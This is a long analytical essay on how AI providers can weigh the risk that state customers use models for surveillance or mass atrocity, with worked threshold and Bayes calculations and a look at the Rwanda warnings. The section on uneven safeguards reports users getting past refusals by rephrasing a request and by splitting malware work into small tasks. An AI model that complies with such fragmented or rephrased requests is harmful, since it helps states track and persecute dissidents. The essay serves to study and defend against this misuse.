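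Comparing a probability with a threshold is only as reliable as the probability estimate. For example, a model might estimate a country's risk of mass killing at 5%. If the historical average is right and the model underestimates every country's risk by the same proportion, the true risk is nearly 9%. If the rate since 2017 is the better guide, it is about 2%. A step with a 1% threshold is justified in either case, but the provider can't be sure that a step with a 5% threshold is.

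The provider should also use the percentages rather than the "high risk" label, which is a yes-or-no forecast with a cutoff that someone else chose. Richardson found that a yes-or-no rainfall forecast gave up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast to users with a cost-loss ratio of about 30%, but no benefit to those with ratios below 20% or above 60%. Probabilities helped a much wider range of users because each could choose a suitable threshold.

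### Why milder steps need less evidence

A mild restriction inconveniences innocent customers only slightly, so a provider can impose it at a much lower probability of harm than a severe one would require. The table applies the formula to four steps on a response ladder. The inputs are invented, and the harm H is 100 throughout.

| Step | Cost (C) | Share of harm prevented (r) | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the next milder step |
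|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 0.05 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Feature limits | 0.5 | 25% | 2% | 3% |
| Suspension | 2 | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Termination | 6 | 50% | 12% | 40% |

The last column matters most when a provider has several options, because a provider that compares termination only with doing nothing will end contracts too readily. Termination is better than doing nothing if the chance of abuse is above 12%. But suspension already prevents 40% of the harm, so termination adds only another 10 percentage points, at an extra cost of 4. Termination is therefore better than suspension only if the chance of abuse is above 4/(0.10 × 100), or 40%.

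The flagged accounts in the earlier example each had a 0.94% chance of belonging to an abuser. With these thresholds, that is enough for closer monitoring but not for limiting the service. If the reviewers then confirm that an account is abusive, the chance rises to 47%, which is enough to end the contract, even though more than half of the customers terminated this way would be innocent. If the provider finds that intolerable, it has underestimated the harm of a wrongful termination and should raise C.

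A provider can also reduce the harm a restriction does to innocent customers by making it reversible. Suppose an innocent customer would lose a year of service if the provider ended their contract, but only two weeks if it suspended them until investigators cleared them. If the harm to the customer is proportional to the time lost, suspension does 1/26 as much. If suspension also prevented as much harm from abuse as termination, a 20% threshold for acting would fall to less than 1%.

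That calculation makes two assumptions that favor suspension. It assumes that suspension prevents as much harm as termination, which is true only if the investigators identify the real abusers and keep them suspended. It also assumes that two weeks without service would do a hospital 1/26 as much harm as losing service for a year. The fraction may be far higher, since a hospital that lost service for a year would have most of that year to find a replacement.

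Some steps don't affect customers. Ulfelder argues that a forecast is useful even if it only prompts people to plan for a crisis they had thought unlikely. A provider could respond to rising risk in a country by listing its government customers there, checking what its contracts allow and finding out which copies of its models it can still switch off. If no crisis followed, the provider would have wasted only some staff time.

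Monitoring is more harmful than the table suggests. The table counts reading one customer's traffic as a small intrusion, but in the earlier example the provider would read the traffic of about 10,000 innocent customers. Their conversations may include medical questions or a journalist's notes. If the provider stores these conversations, a government may later demand them and could use them to persecute people.

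### Combining country and customer warnings

A provider often has both an estimate of national risk and some evidence about a customer. Bayes' rule combines them. It starts from the prior, which is the probability of abuse before the provider considers the new evidence, and multiplies the odds by the strength of the evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the customer is an abuser ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

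Suppose two customers send the same requests, and an abuser is 20 times as likely to send them as an innocent customer. If the first customer's prior probability of being an abuser is 1%, multiplying the odds by 20 raises them from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of 20/119, or 17%. If the second customer's prior is 5%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 20:19, which is a probability of 20/39, or 51%. With the thresholds in the table above, the provider would suspend the first customer and end its contract with the second.

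A provider's initial estimate of how likely a customer is to abuse its service should come from comparable customers. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters when forecasting wars between states. Almost no pair of countries fights in a given year, but about 61% of international crises since 1945 that began with a violent act escalated to serious clashes or full-scale war. Of those that began with a non-violent military move, such as a mobilisation, 19% did. An interior ministry should likewise be compared with other interior ministries that have similar powers, rather than with a million mostly private accounts.

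A provider can easily count the same evidence twice. If a newspaper report about police killings has already raised its estimate of a country's risk, it can't treat the report as fresh evidence about the police force as well. It also double-counts if it takes its prior from ministries that ask for face matching and then counts the request for face matching against the ministry.

The other mistake is to assume that a warning sign is equally strong evidence everywhere. An army defending its country against an invasion will have many legitimate reasons to ask for help with satellite images. If an abuser in that setting is only five times more likely than a legitimate customer to make such requests, rather than 20 times, a 5% prior probability of abuse rises to 21% instead of 51%.

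### From national risk to customer risk

A country's forecast risk of mass killing doesn't measure how likely a given customer there is to commit abuse. If the country's risk is 7.5%, a provider can't use that figure as the prior for a ministry there, and still less for a hospital.

To get from one to the other, it has to estimate how likely the customer is to commit abuse if a mass killing begins, and how likely if none does:

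chance of abuse = (national risk × chance of abuse if a mass killing begins) + (chance of no mass killing × chance of abuse in that case)

Suppose an interior ministry has a 20% chance of using a model for grave abuse if a mass killing begins, and a 0.5% chance otherwise. For a children's hospital, the chances are 0.1% and 0.01%. These numbers are invented. The last column assumes the same evidence as before, which is 20 times more likely to appear if the customer is an abuser than if it isn't.

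| Customer | National risk of mass killing | Chance of abuse before the evidence | Chance of abuse after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior ministry | 1.6% | 0.8% | 14% |
| Interior ministry | 7.5% | 2.0% | 29% |
| Children's hospital | 7.5% | 0.02% | 0.3% |

The second country's risk of mass killing is almost five times the first's, but its ministry's chance of abuse is less than two and a half times as high, because some abuse occurs without mass killing. Given the evidence, the ministry's chance of abuse falls in the range for suspension in both countries, while the hospital's is too low even for closer monitoring. The type of customer matters far more here than the country.

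A country's low risk of mass killing can also be falsely reassuring, because it barely reflects less severe repression. If an interior ministry has a 10% chance of using a model for such repression when there is no mass killing, its total risk of abuse stays at about 10% even in the lowest-ranked countries.

### Can anyone put a price on a massacre?

These calculations may seem absurd or offensive to someone who thinks no number can stand for people's lives. Ulfelder agrees that no amount of money can repair the damage done by mass murder. He still thinks imperfect forecasts are worth using if waiting does great harm, or if prevention is fairly cheap and sometimes works.

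In Richardson's broader version of the cost-loss model, however, decision-makers only have to say which outcomes they prefer, without putting a money value on them. A provider's leaders could imagine 50 ministries with the same warning against them, one of which is preparing a massacre, and ask whether they would suspend all 50 to stop that one. If so, they could ask the same about one in 200, and keep raising the number until they find it hard to choose. The probability at that point is their threshold for suspension. Richardson expects most people to be risk-averse and so to act at lower probabilities than a financial calculation would suggest.

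A provider that refuses to set an explicit threshold still makes the trade-off. If it suspends customers at a 20% chance of abuse and leaves them alone at 10%, it has a threshold somewhere between the two, even though it hasn't examined that choice.

The model assumes that the decision-maker both pays for protection and suffers the loss. But a provider that ignores a warning keeps the customer's fees, while the harm falls on people who may never have heard of it. If the provider measures H by the damage to its own reputation, it will get a threshold that suits its finances. H has to be the harm to the victims, and C has to include the harm that acting does to innocent users. The provider's own lost revenue is the part of C that deserves the most suspicion.

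The formula also gives a troubling answer when r is very small. If a rival would immediately replace the service, restricting access prevents almost no harm, so the formula would let the provider keep selling to a customer it knew to be murderous. The UN Guiding Principles do not excuse a company for contributing to an abuse just because a rival would do the same. A provider should therefore use the threshold only when it is unsure what a customer is doing. Once it knows that it is contributing to grave abuse, it should stop, even if a competitor takes over the contract.

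### Is it fair to judge a customer by its country?

A provider that uses Bayes' rule can treat two customers differently because of where they are, even if they behave identically. This is harder to defend because the Early Warning Project's scores are based partly on region, ethnic diversity and infant mortality. A clinic in Chad that was set up to reduce infant deaths could come under more suspicion partly because infant mortality there is high.

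Such variables can also make dangerous customers look safer. The biggest factor in Venezuela's low rank was its location in the Americas. A rule that relied on the score would favor Venezuela's police because of where they are, despite the evidence of torture.

The best argument for using country information anyway is that ignoring it is unfair to other people. Suppose three-quarters of a provider's customers are in countries where the prior is 1%, and the rest are in countries where it is 5%. The average is 2%. Now suppose one customer in each group shows a warning sign that is eight times as likely if a customer is abusing the service as if they aren't. With the correct priors, the chance of abuse is 7% for the customer in the safer country and 30% for the other. A provider that used the average for everyone would put both at 14%. Under the thresholds in the earlier table, it would wrongly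 suspend the customer in the safer country. It would also underestimate the danger to people in the other country, who are the most likely victims.

This argument works for police forces, armies and ministries, whose conduct depends heavily on the government they serve. It is much weaker for clinics, schools and private users. As the hospital example showed, national risk barely changes the probability that these customers will commit abuse, so a provider would gain almost nothing from counting it against them.

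Even for security agencies, the country score alone should only prompt closer scrutiny. Taking away a service should require evidence about the customer's own conduct. A police force can respond to an accusation that it used a model to track a minority, but it isn't responsible for its country's infant mortality rate. The provider could also base the score on variables that describe how the government behaves, such as political killings and bans on parties, and leave out region and population. The score would be somewhat less accurate, but the provider could explain it to the customer.

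This compromise would protect a secret police force that uses an air-gapped system, because the provider may never see evidence of abuse there. With such a customer, the provider has to use what it knows about the country before delivery, when refusing the sale doesn't take the service away from anyone who already depends on it.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

The formula can stop being useful when the possible harm is vast. If H is 10 million times the cost of a restriction, and the restriction would prevent half of it, the threshold for acting is a one in 5 million chance of harm. No provider could show that a customer's chance of contributing to a genocide is lower than that, so it would have to restrict every customer, whatever the evidence about them.

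Part of the answer is that the example combines an enormous H with an implausibly large r. Cutting off one customer's access to a language model would rarely prevent half of a genocide. If it would prevent one-millionth of the harm, rH is 10 and the threshold is 10%. A provider that uses the whole death toll as H must set r to the share of that toll its restriction would prevent.

Restricting access can also cause unlikely disasters. A provider that cuts off a country might disable a service that warns villagers of approaching militias, or one that tracks an epidemic. If it counts such disasters only for restricting or only for not restricting, its assessment will always favour the other option.

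Forecasters also can't reliably estimate very small probabilities. The record of mass killings may help them tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk, but not a risk of one in 5 million from one in 500 million, even though those two numbers lead to opposite decisions in this example. A provider could therefore set a minimum probability, such as 0.5%, below which an estimate alone never triggers a restriction. Any such minimum is arbitrary, and a provider that uses one will sometimes dismiss a faint warning that proves right.

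A minimum of this kind still lets a provider act on small probabilities. Landau argues that mass killings are so destructive that people should try to prevent them even though they are unlikely in any one country. A 2% chance that a customer is preparing one is well above the minimum. It would justify monitoring the customer more closely and asking them some hard questions, though they are almost certainly innocent.

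## What can a provider know about its customers' conduct?

Closer monitoring helps only if a provider can tell abuse from ordinary work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains some of the most detailed public evidence on this. One chapter covers surveillance operations that the company found and stopped between January and July 2026, in which state bodies, their contractors and spyware firms used Claude to build surveillance tools or to analyse what they had collected.

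Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable or new, and it warns that they "aren't typical misuse". The cases show what a provider can find, but a provider can't use them to estimate what share of customers commit such abuse.

### What Anthropic found

One subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, the platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and can compile a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and the subscriber designed the platform to bypass that requirement.

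Claude helped to design the software but did not analyse the people under surveillance, so Anthropic's evidence came from requests for engineering help. The warning sign was the software's purpose. An engineer at a phone company might also want help with searching call records, but would have little reason to remove a check for a court order. The client's history made the requests more alarming, because Human Rights Watch and the US State Department had documented that Mali's security services detained and abducted journalists and opposition figures.

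Anthropic banned the account and added detection for similar work. The ban ended the consultant's access to Claude but did not affect the platform, which ran on local computers and used other models.

Four more operations had links to the Chinese state. In one, a religious affairs intelligence unit compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners, and noted anything that might give officials leverage over them. Anthropic says such work once took many teams of analysts, whereas this one office produced thousands of investigations a month.

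Another operation involved a city's cyber police, a police academy student and a local state security bureau. The student obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. The bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad and researched the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It also wrote a manual on using AI for this work.

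Contractors appear to have run the other two Chinese operations. One tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur units in the Syrian army, and used Claude to assess people's vulnerabilities and write to them in the local dialect. The other turned 15 to 30 or more news articles a day into government briefings that presented dissidents and foreign media as threats. Anthropic banned the accounts in all four operations.

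Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked Iranian units. One unit analysed 155,216 tweets and singled out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other, based in Qom, built a browser extension disguised as a prayer-times tool and used it to harvest people's identities from social networks. Both units supplied data to a shared system that held files on people's beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts. One of the units belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, but Anthropic does not say how many of those profiles involved Claude.

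Other Iranian users worked separately from these units. One profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Another helped build a domestic surveillance system that combined number-plate recognition with phone tracking, and used the same account to study US naval forces. Anthropic banned that account and shared what it had learned with government authorities.

Anthropic says very little about how long these customers had used Claude before the company stopped them. The recruitment effort in Syria lasted several days, and one of the Chinese police cases ran for many sessions without intervention. Without start dates, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic usually catches such work within a week or after a year.

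### Who was behind the accounts?

Anthropic gave a formal confidence level for only some of its attributions.

| Operation | Who Anthropic thinks was responsible | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malian interception platform | A consultant working with state intelligence | "Likely" |
| Dossiers on religious figures | A unit aligned with the Chinese government | No level given |
| Monitoring of petitioners and dissidents | Users linked to Chinese city police and state security | No level given |
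| Recruitment in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security | Low |
| Daily news briefings | A contractor with Chinese government clients | Medium |
| Tweet analysis and browser extension | Units tied to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security bodies | High |

The low rating in the Syrian case applies to the judgment that a contractor, rather than the security service itself, was using the account. A provider can ban the account despite that uncertainty, because it only needs to know what the account did. To restrict a ministry, however, it needs evidence that the user worked for that ministry.

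Much of the evidence about users' identities came from the users themselves. In a propaganda case, Iranian users hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which route traffic through a computer elsewhere. But they named their institutions and roles in conversation, and some of their documents carried official footers. Similarly, according to NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help*, a Chinese official's use of ChatGPT helped OpenAI's investigators uncover a worldwide campaign against critics of the Chinese Communist Party.

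Investigators also compare technical traces. Anthropic found that two of the Chinese police cases shared a commercial VPN server, but unrelated people may use the same service. A user can also lie about working for a state. Sometimes the account's owner is a victim. In one hacking case that Anthropic investigated, criminals used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks, so punishing the key's owner would have hurt the wrong party.

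### Why the safeguards worked unevenly

A provider's first defences are usually automatic. The model may refuse a request, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, may flag it for review. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the Chinese police cases. In one case, Claude refused to produce a surveillance report, but the user rephrased the request and obtained the guidance that named ten citizens. In another, Claude complied throughout.

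In the Iranian cases, the safeguards worked better against openly abusive requests than against technical ones. Claude refused the two units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but accepted many requests for surveillance software. Another Iranian user was building malware to spy on people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from this user, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small web-development tasks.

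Because each task can look harmless on its own, a provider has to examine many of them together. It can look for fixed report templates, the same job run every morning, official jargon, or instructions to act as an intelligence analyst. To do this, it has to store a customer's traffic for some time and work out which accounts the same customer controls. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, so a review of any single account could have missed most of the operation.

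Anthropic had little reason to invent failures of its own safeguards, so its reports of them are fairly credible. Its claims about how far it disrupted each operation deserve more caution, because outsiders can't inspect the accounts involved.

### Checking who the customer is

Identity and ownership checks establish who is buying and who controls the buyer. They would not necessarily have revealed that the Malian consultant's client was the intelligence service. Searching the customer list for that service would probably have found nothing.

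A provider that knows who owns a customer still has to decide how to act on that knowledge. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed their Singapore sales to Chinese-owned firms, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*. OpenAI defended its policy, saying "We don't think nationality alone should decide access" (quoted by The News International). The policy blocks direct access from mainland China but allows some Chinese-owned firms to use OpenAI's models in places where the company can watch for misuse.

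Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese firms and their foreign subsidiaries. But it admits that this ban is hard to enforce, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), and in July it had only just begun to block users' workarounds. Google, which sells in Hong Kong, acknowledges that users can easily evade location-based limits.

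A ban based on ownership fails if a buyer hides its owner. OpenAI's policy depends on noticing misuse. In June 2026, it cut off users linked to Alibaba whom it suspected of distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers, and informed the US government. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for distillation, which usually takes many requests. It would find it much harder to spot a subsidiary passing a few surveillance reports to its parent company each week.

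### Evidence from records, staff and outsiders

A provider can learn a good deal about its customers without reading any prompts. Its business records include invoices, support requests and the hours its engineers spent with each customer. Microsoft relied on such records when it investigated an Israeli military unit. These records are most useful for large customers. A sudden rise in an army's use of translation, for example, is a good reason to ask what the army is translating, though the rise might have an innocent cause.

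Employees may know things that aren't in the records, because customers tell engineers and salespeople what they want a system to do. Employees need a way to report concerns to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the contract. Leaders also have to heed those warnings, which the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI's executives did not do.

A provider can also learn about its customers from other providers. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after being removed, and the tip led Anthropic to a political influence operation in Kenya. Sharing tips makes it harder for a banned customer to move to a competitor. It can also spread mistakes, so a company that receives a tip should investigate for itself, as Anthropic did.

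Journalists sometimes identify an abuser before a provider does. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf for a commercial surveillance platform. Anthropic linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a very similar S2T product in February 2023, after finding a company brochure in leaked Colombian military files.

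That was before Claude's public release, so Anthropic could have put S2T on a watch list before the firm was able to become a customer. But a watch list works only if such firms sign up under recognisable names, and S2T was developing products under several brands. Still, the brochure closely matched the account's activity, which strengthened both the journalists' findings and Anthropic's. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the vendor had yet used the project's later stages against real targets.

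Providers rarely see evidence from victims, but human rights researchers can obtain it. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, gives several recent examples in *Counterintelligence for civil society*. In September and October 2026, it reported Pegasus spyware on a Serbian student activist's phone, an Israeli firm's training in influence operations for Angolan government employees, and spyware on devices at Al Jazeera. These cases don't concern AI providers' services, but a provider could check whether the vendors or agencies involved are among its own customers. The drawback is that evidence from a victim's phone usually arrives after the harm has begun.

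### The Citizen Lab researchers' proposals

Three Citizen Lab researchers, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, responded to Anthropic's cases in October 2026. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026) calls on AI companies to help curb transnational repression, in which governments use technology to intimidate critics who live abroad. A summary of their commentary, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), makes proposals on disclosure, detection and evidence, based on the UN Guiding Principles. The researchers want companies to treat such repression as a separate category of threat.

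They praise the detail in Anthropic's report but point out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may face similar operations, and that companies have no standard way of reporting them. A common format would be especially valuable if it included how many accounts each company flagged, reviewed and banned, because outsiders could then begin to estimate how often those flags are correct.

The researchers also want companies to warn the people abusers target. Google and Apple already notify users when state-backed attackers target them, but the targets of an AI-assisted operation may never have used the AI company's service. Pundyk and colleagues therefore recommend warning whole communities, in languages and formats they can understand. This is sometimes safer too, since a direct message from an American AI company could put one of the ten citizens named in the Chinese police case in more danger.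 But a general warning gives people much less guidance on what to do.

They advise companies to detect abuse by looking for a combination of social media monitoring, geolocation, profiling of people's vulnerabilities and guesses about their politics, rather than relying on obvious keywords. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms. A researcher documenting an attack on a village may monitor social media and work out where someone took a video, but has little reason to list witnesses who are short of money. Looking for the combination would still have missed a customer like the Malian consultant, who wanted software and did the profiling elsewhere.

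The researchers also urge companies to keep detailed records of incidents, including evidence of who was responsible. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the Chinese version of the summary, explains that digital repression has sometimes led to physical harm, and that civil lawsuits and criminal investigations have followed. If a provider deletes everything when it bans an account, it may destroy evidence that a victim needs in court. The researchers accept that what a company should keep depends on local law and is still disputed.

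Such an archive would itself be dangerous because it would contain the dossiers. Anyone who stole the records of the Syrian operation might learn which people had money troubles or relatives in Xinjiang. A provider could reduce this risk by encrypting the files, limiting access to a few investigators and deleting the files on a set date unless a court or lawyer asks for them. The summary found no public response to the proposals from any of the four AI companies by 8 November 2026.

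### What stays out of sight

Some customers pay for a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider deletes each prompt and reply once it has delivered the reply. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want this, but a secret police force would want it too. Although a classifier can still check each request as it passes through, investigators can't return to old traffic after a newspaper exposes the customer, or piece together a job that the customer spread over several weeks.

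The provider could keep records that exclude the content, such as the timing of requests and the classifier's scores. It might see a burst of flagged activity in these records, but it could not tell from them whether the customer was tracking dissidents or writing a book about people who do.

When a provider sells through a reseller, it can miss an end user who produces a dossier every morning, because that person's requests are mixed with those of thousands of others. The provider could require the reseller to attach a consistent code to each end user's requests, which would let the provider spot patterns without learning anyone's name. It would still need the reseller to identify the person behind a suspicious code.

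If a customer runs an air-gapped copy of the model, the provider has to rely on journalists, victims, staff who installed the system, or any inspections the contract allows to learn how it is used. Even when the provider hosts the model, it may see only part of what the customer is doing. In the Syrian case, the user collected messages with other tools and brought them to Claude for analysis. The Malian consultant used Claude for the engineering and other models for the surveillance.

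A lack of warning signs is weak evidence of innocence unless the provider had a good chance of seeing them. Suppose a ministry has a 5% chance of being an abuser, and innocent ministries never trigger an alarm. If monitoring would catch 80% of abusers within a year, a year without an alarm reduces the chance to about 1%. If it would catch only 10%, the chance is still about 4.5%. If the ministry uses an air-gapped copy, where monitoring would catch no abusers, the chance stays at 5%.

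A customer may also have moved its most abusive work elsewhere. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says the company has seen users switch to open-source models when its safeguards or bans became too much trouble. If a suspicious account goes inactive, the provider shouldn't conclude that the abuse has stopped.

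### Does detecting abuse mean spying on users?

Besides intruding on innocent customers, monitoring can flag the people it is meant to protect. A system that detects police officers tracking dissidents may also flag an exiled dissident who uploads a leaked police dossier for translation, because that activity could look much like the work of the unit that wrote it.

Providers may also use what they see of customers' conduct to protect themselves. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic told the police about a user after talk of killing everyone at the company, but did not hand over the conversations. The police did not arrest the user, who later said that the talk of buying a gun had not been serious. Withholding the conversations protected some of the user's privacy, but it also made the police rely on the judgment of the company that felt threatened.

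Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said of this case that AI companies risk heavy liability if they fail to report someone who then commits a crime. He sees growing pressure on them to report too much. The American Prospect warns that AI companies could gain more access to federal intelligence and more influence over what agencies regard as a threat if the US government classed them as critical infrastructure.

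These are serious objections, but customers aren't the only people with a right to privacy. The Malian platform covered about 25 million SIM cards, and their users had no say in whether a consultant could use Claude to build it. If Anthropic had never examined the consultant's requests, it would have put one customer's privacy ahead of that of the SIM users.

One compromise is to monitor only government customers, since a ministry has a weaker claim to privacy than a person does and can agree to closer checks in its contract. But this would miss cases like the Malian consultant, who was a single subscriber, and the Iranian malware developer, who used free accounts. State agencies could avoid scrutiny by having an employee or contractor open a private account.

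A provider can justify automatically screening all hosted accounts for a few grave abuses if people read only what the system flags. It should tell users what it looks for, delete unflagged traffic after a short period, and record each time an employee opens a conversation. An outside auditor could check those records. A broad search for anything suspicious is much harder to justify, because it would expose far more innocent people to review.

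Even this limited screening requires a tradeoff over how long to keep unflagged traffic. A provider that deletes it after 30 days may lose the early stages of an operation built over six months. Keeping it for a year lets the provider reconstruct more of that operation, but also means holding a year of private conversations that a thief or a government could obtain.

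## Why do governments and the UN fail to act on accurate warnings?

A provider may find that a customer is committing abuse and still do nothing, just as governments and the UN have repeatedly failed to act on accurate warnings of mass killing. Scholars call this failure the warning-response gap and explain it in two main ways.

The older explanation is that the warnings were clear but leaders lacked the political will to act. *The Warning That Was Ignored*, a page by the US documentary series Frontline, takes this view of the 1994 Rwandan genocide. It says everything a UN informant reported that January "came true three months later".

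*Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) disputes this explanation. It argues that many supposed warnings were ambiguous or unpersuasive, and that hindsight makes them look clearer and more numerous than they were.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If leaders understood the danger and refused to act, clearer reports would achieve little, but a rule requiring them to act might help. If the reports were vague, such a rule would rarely apply, because nobody would have shown that its conditions were met.

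### Warning as persuasion

*Warning about War* compares three governments (the US, the UK and Germany) and three international organisations (the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe). Its main cases are Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. It covers warnings from officials, journalists and campaign groups. The researchers interviewed people who had received warnings and analysed press and NGO reports from before the conflicts, according to Duck of Minerva (2011), a blog on world politics.

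The book separates indications of danger, such as a shipment of rifles, from warnings, which make claims about what the indications mean. The book's Rwanda chapter, *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), names three kinds of claim: knowledge (what is likely to happen), relevance (why it matters to the recipient) and action (what the recipient could do).

For an AI provider, a list of names in a customer's prompts would be a warning sign. An analyst makes three claims by reporting that a police unit is probably choosing people to detain, that the company's model is sorting them, and that the company should suspend the account today.

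De Franco summarises what makes a warning persuasive in her essay for the collection by Zapata and colleagues, which draws on seven conflicts. The warning should be specific about the danger and explain how that danger affects the recipient's interests. It is more likely to succeed if the recipient knows and trusts the person giving it, and if it agrees with other sources. A busy official may set aside a warning that comes very early.

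The recipient of a warning also needs a feasible way to act on it. USIP's *Early Warning*, a chapter from a US task force on preventing genocide, concludes that good analysis has little effect if it reaches policymakers without practical ideas for prevention. Many task force members recalled that, when they were in government, warnings reached them only after violence had gained momentum. By that stage, the remaining options are costly and risky.

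These findings come from comparing a few complicated cases, so they can't show how much each factor matters. The reasoning may also be circular, because it is easy to call a warning unpersuasive once we know it failed. A leader who doesn't want to act will be hard to persuade however good the evidence is, so unpersuasive warnings and unwilling leaders overlap as explanations.

### Who warned whom about Rwanda?

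In August 1993, Rwanda's Hutu-led government signed a peace agreement with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army. The UN sent peacekeepers under a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire, who reported to a department in New York headed by Kofi Annan. On 6 April 1994, someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, and the genocide began within hours. About 800,000 people died in roughly 100 days, according to the independent inquiry the UN published in 1999.

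| Date | Who gave the warning | What it said | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1993 | Waly Bacre Ndiaye, a UN human rights investigator, in a public report | Attackers had "targeted" Tutsi victims "solely because of their membership of a certain ethnic group" | The team planning the peacekeeping mission did not know about the report |
| 11 January 1994 | Dallaire, to the UN secretary-general's military adviser | An informant had orders to register all Tutsi in the capital and "suspects it is for their extermination" | New York forbade a raid on an arms cache and told Dallaire to confront the president |
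| 2 February 1994 | Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, the UN's chief envoy in Rwanda, to New York | Militias were "stockpiling and may possibly be preparing to distribute arms" | New York refused to let the peacekeepers take an active part in seizing weapons |
| 23 February 1994 | Dallaire, to New York | "any spark on the security side could have catastrophic consequences" | The peacekeepers' mandate stayed the same |

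The January cable is the best known of these warnings. In *Request for Protection of Informant*, Dallaire (1994) passed on the claims of a man who trained the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia. The man said his personnel could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. He also described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops. He offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons if the UN protected him and his family. Dallaire intended to act within 36 hours.

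Annan's deputy, Iqbal Riza, answered within hours, telling the mission to do nothing until it had clear guidance. In his next cable, he rejected the raid because it exceeded the mandate the UN Security Council had given the peacekeepers. He instructed Dallaire and Booh Booh to tell Habyarimana what they knew, and to inform the Belgian, French and US ambassadors. The president promised to investigate but never reported back. The head of his party reportedly ordered his people to hand out weapons faster.

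Annan and Riza did not brief the secretary-general on the cable, according to the inquiry, and the Security Council did not hear of it either. On 7 April, Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium then withdrew its troops, which the informant had said was the militia's aim.

### How each side reads the record

The UN inquiry supports much of the political-will explanation. It found that UN headquarters and several governments had information about death lists, arms deliveries, hate propaganda and a threat to exterminate Tutsi. Governments had also been reluctant to commit much. Dallaire's planning team thought the mission needed 4,500 troops, but the US suggested sending 100. The proposed mandate included helping to recover illegal weapons, but the Security Council then removed that task.

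*(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* argues that most of the documents people later cited as warnings contained no warning. Even Dallaire's January cable is less direct than its reputation suggests. Its subject line is about protecting an informant, extermination first comes up in the sixth paragraph, as the informant's suspicion, and Dallaire admits that the whole story might be a trap.

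The informant, Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, was also hard to assess. Dobbs (2014) reconstructed his story from tribunal records and declassified cables. A Belgian intelligence analyst distrusted him as a deserter who might want money or asylum. French diplomats found his account plausible but thought it could be disinformation meant to discredit the president.

The international tribunal for Rwanda later confirmed that the army had armed and trained the militia. But its judges were not convinced that the purpose at the time was to exterminate Tutsi rather than prepare for renewed war with the RPF. They also doubted that Turatsinze had orders to register every Tutsi in the capital, because other evidence suggested the lists covered only suspected RPF collaborators.

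The word "genocide" could also mislead readers. *Early Warning for the Prevention of Genocide and Mass Atrocities* (Woocher, 2007) quotes two researchers, Howard Adelman and Astri Suhrke, on why. If the killing of 300 Tutsi already counted legally as genocide, a warning of genocide might suggest that only a few hundred more people would die. Dallaire himself was unsure what he was seeing, and on 2 March he told ambassadors he doubted that recent killings in the capital had an ethnic motive.

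Later accounts have made the January warning look better than it was. Frontline claims that everything in it came true, but the tribunal rejected some of the details. An encyclopedia entry, *Early Warning*, says that the UN stopped Dallaire from seizing 500,000 machetes, but he mentioned 135 rifles and no machetes in his cable.

The persuasion explanation is therefore right that officials in New York could not have known that a genocide was coming, but that doesn't excuse how they handled their doubts. Within three days of the cable, Turatsinze had shown a peacekeeper about 50 rifles at the party's headquarters and led him to a larger cache elsewhere, which confirmed part of his story. The UN still refused to protect him. He then declined to hand over the lists he claimed to have made and vanished in February.

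The officials could also easily have told the Security Council about the cable and kept pressing the president. The UN inquiry accepted their decision that a raid was outside the mandate but called the lack of follow-up "incomprehensible". A warning too weak to justify a military raid can still justify easier steps.

Duck of Minerva's summary of the early research goes beyond the evidence when it says that the Rwandan genocide "could not have been prevented". Its reason is that valid warnings emerged only once the conflict was escalating. Ambiguous warnings help explain why nobody acted, but they don't show that a larger force would have failed.

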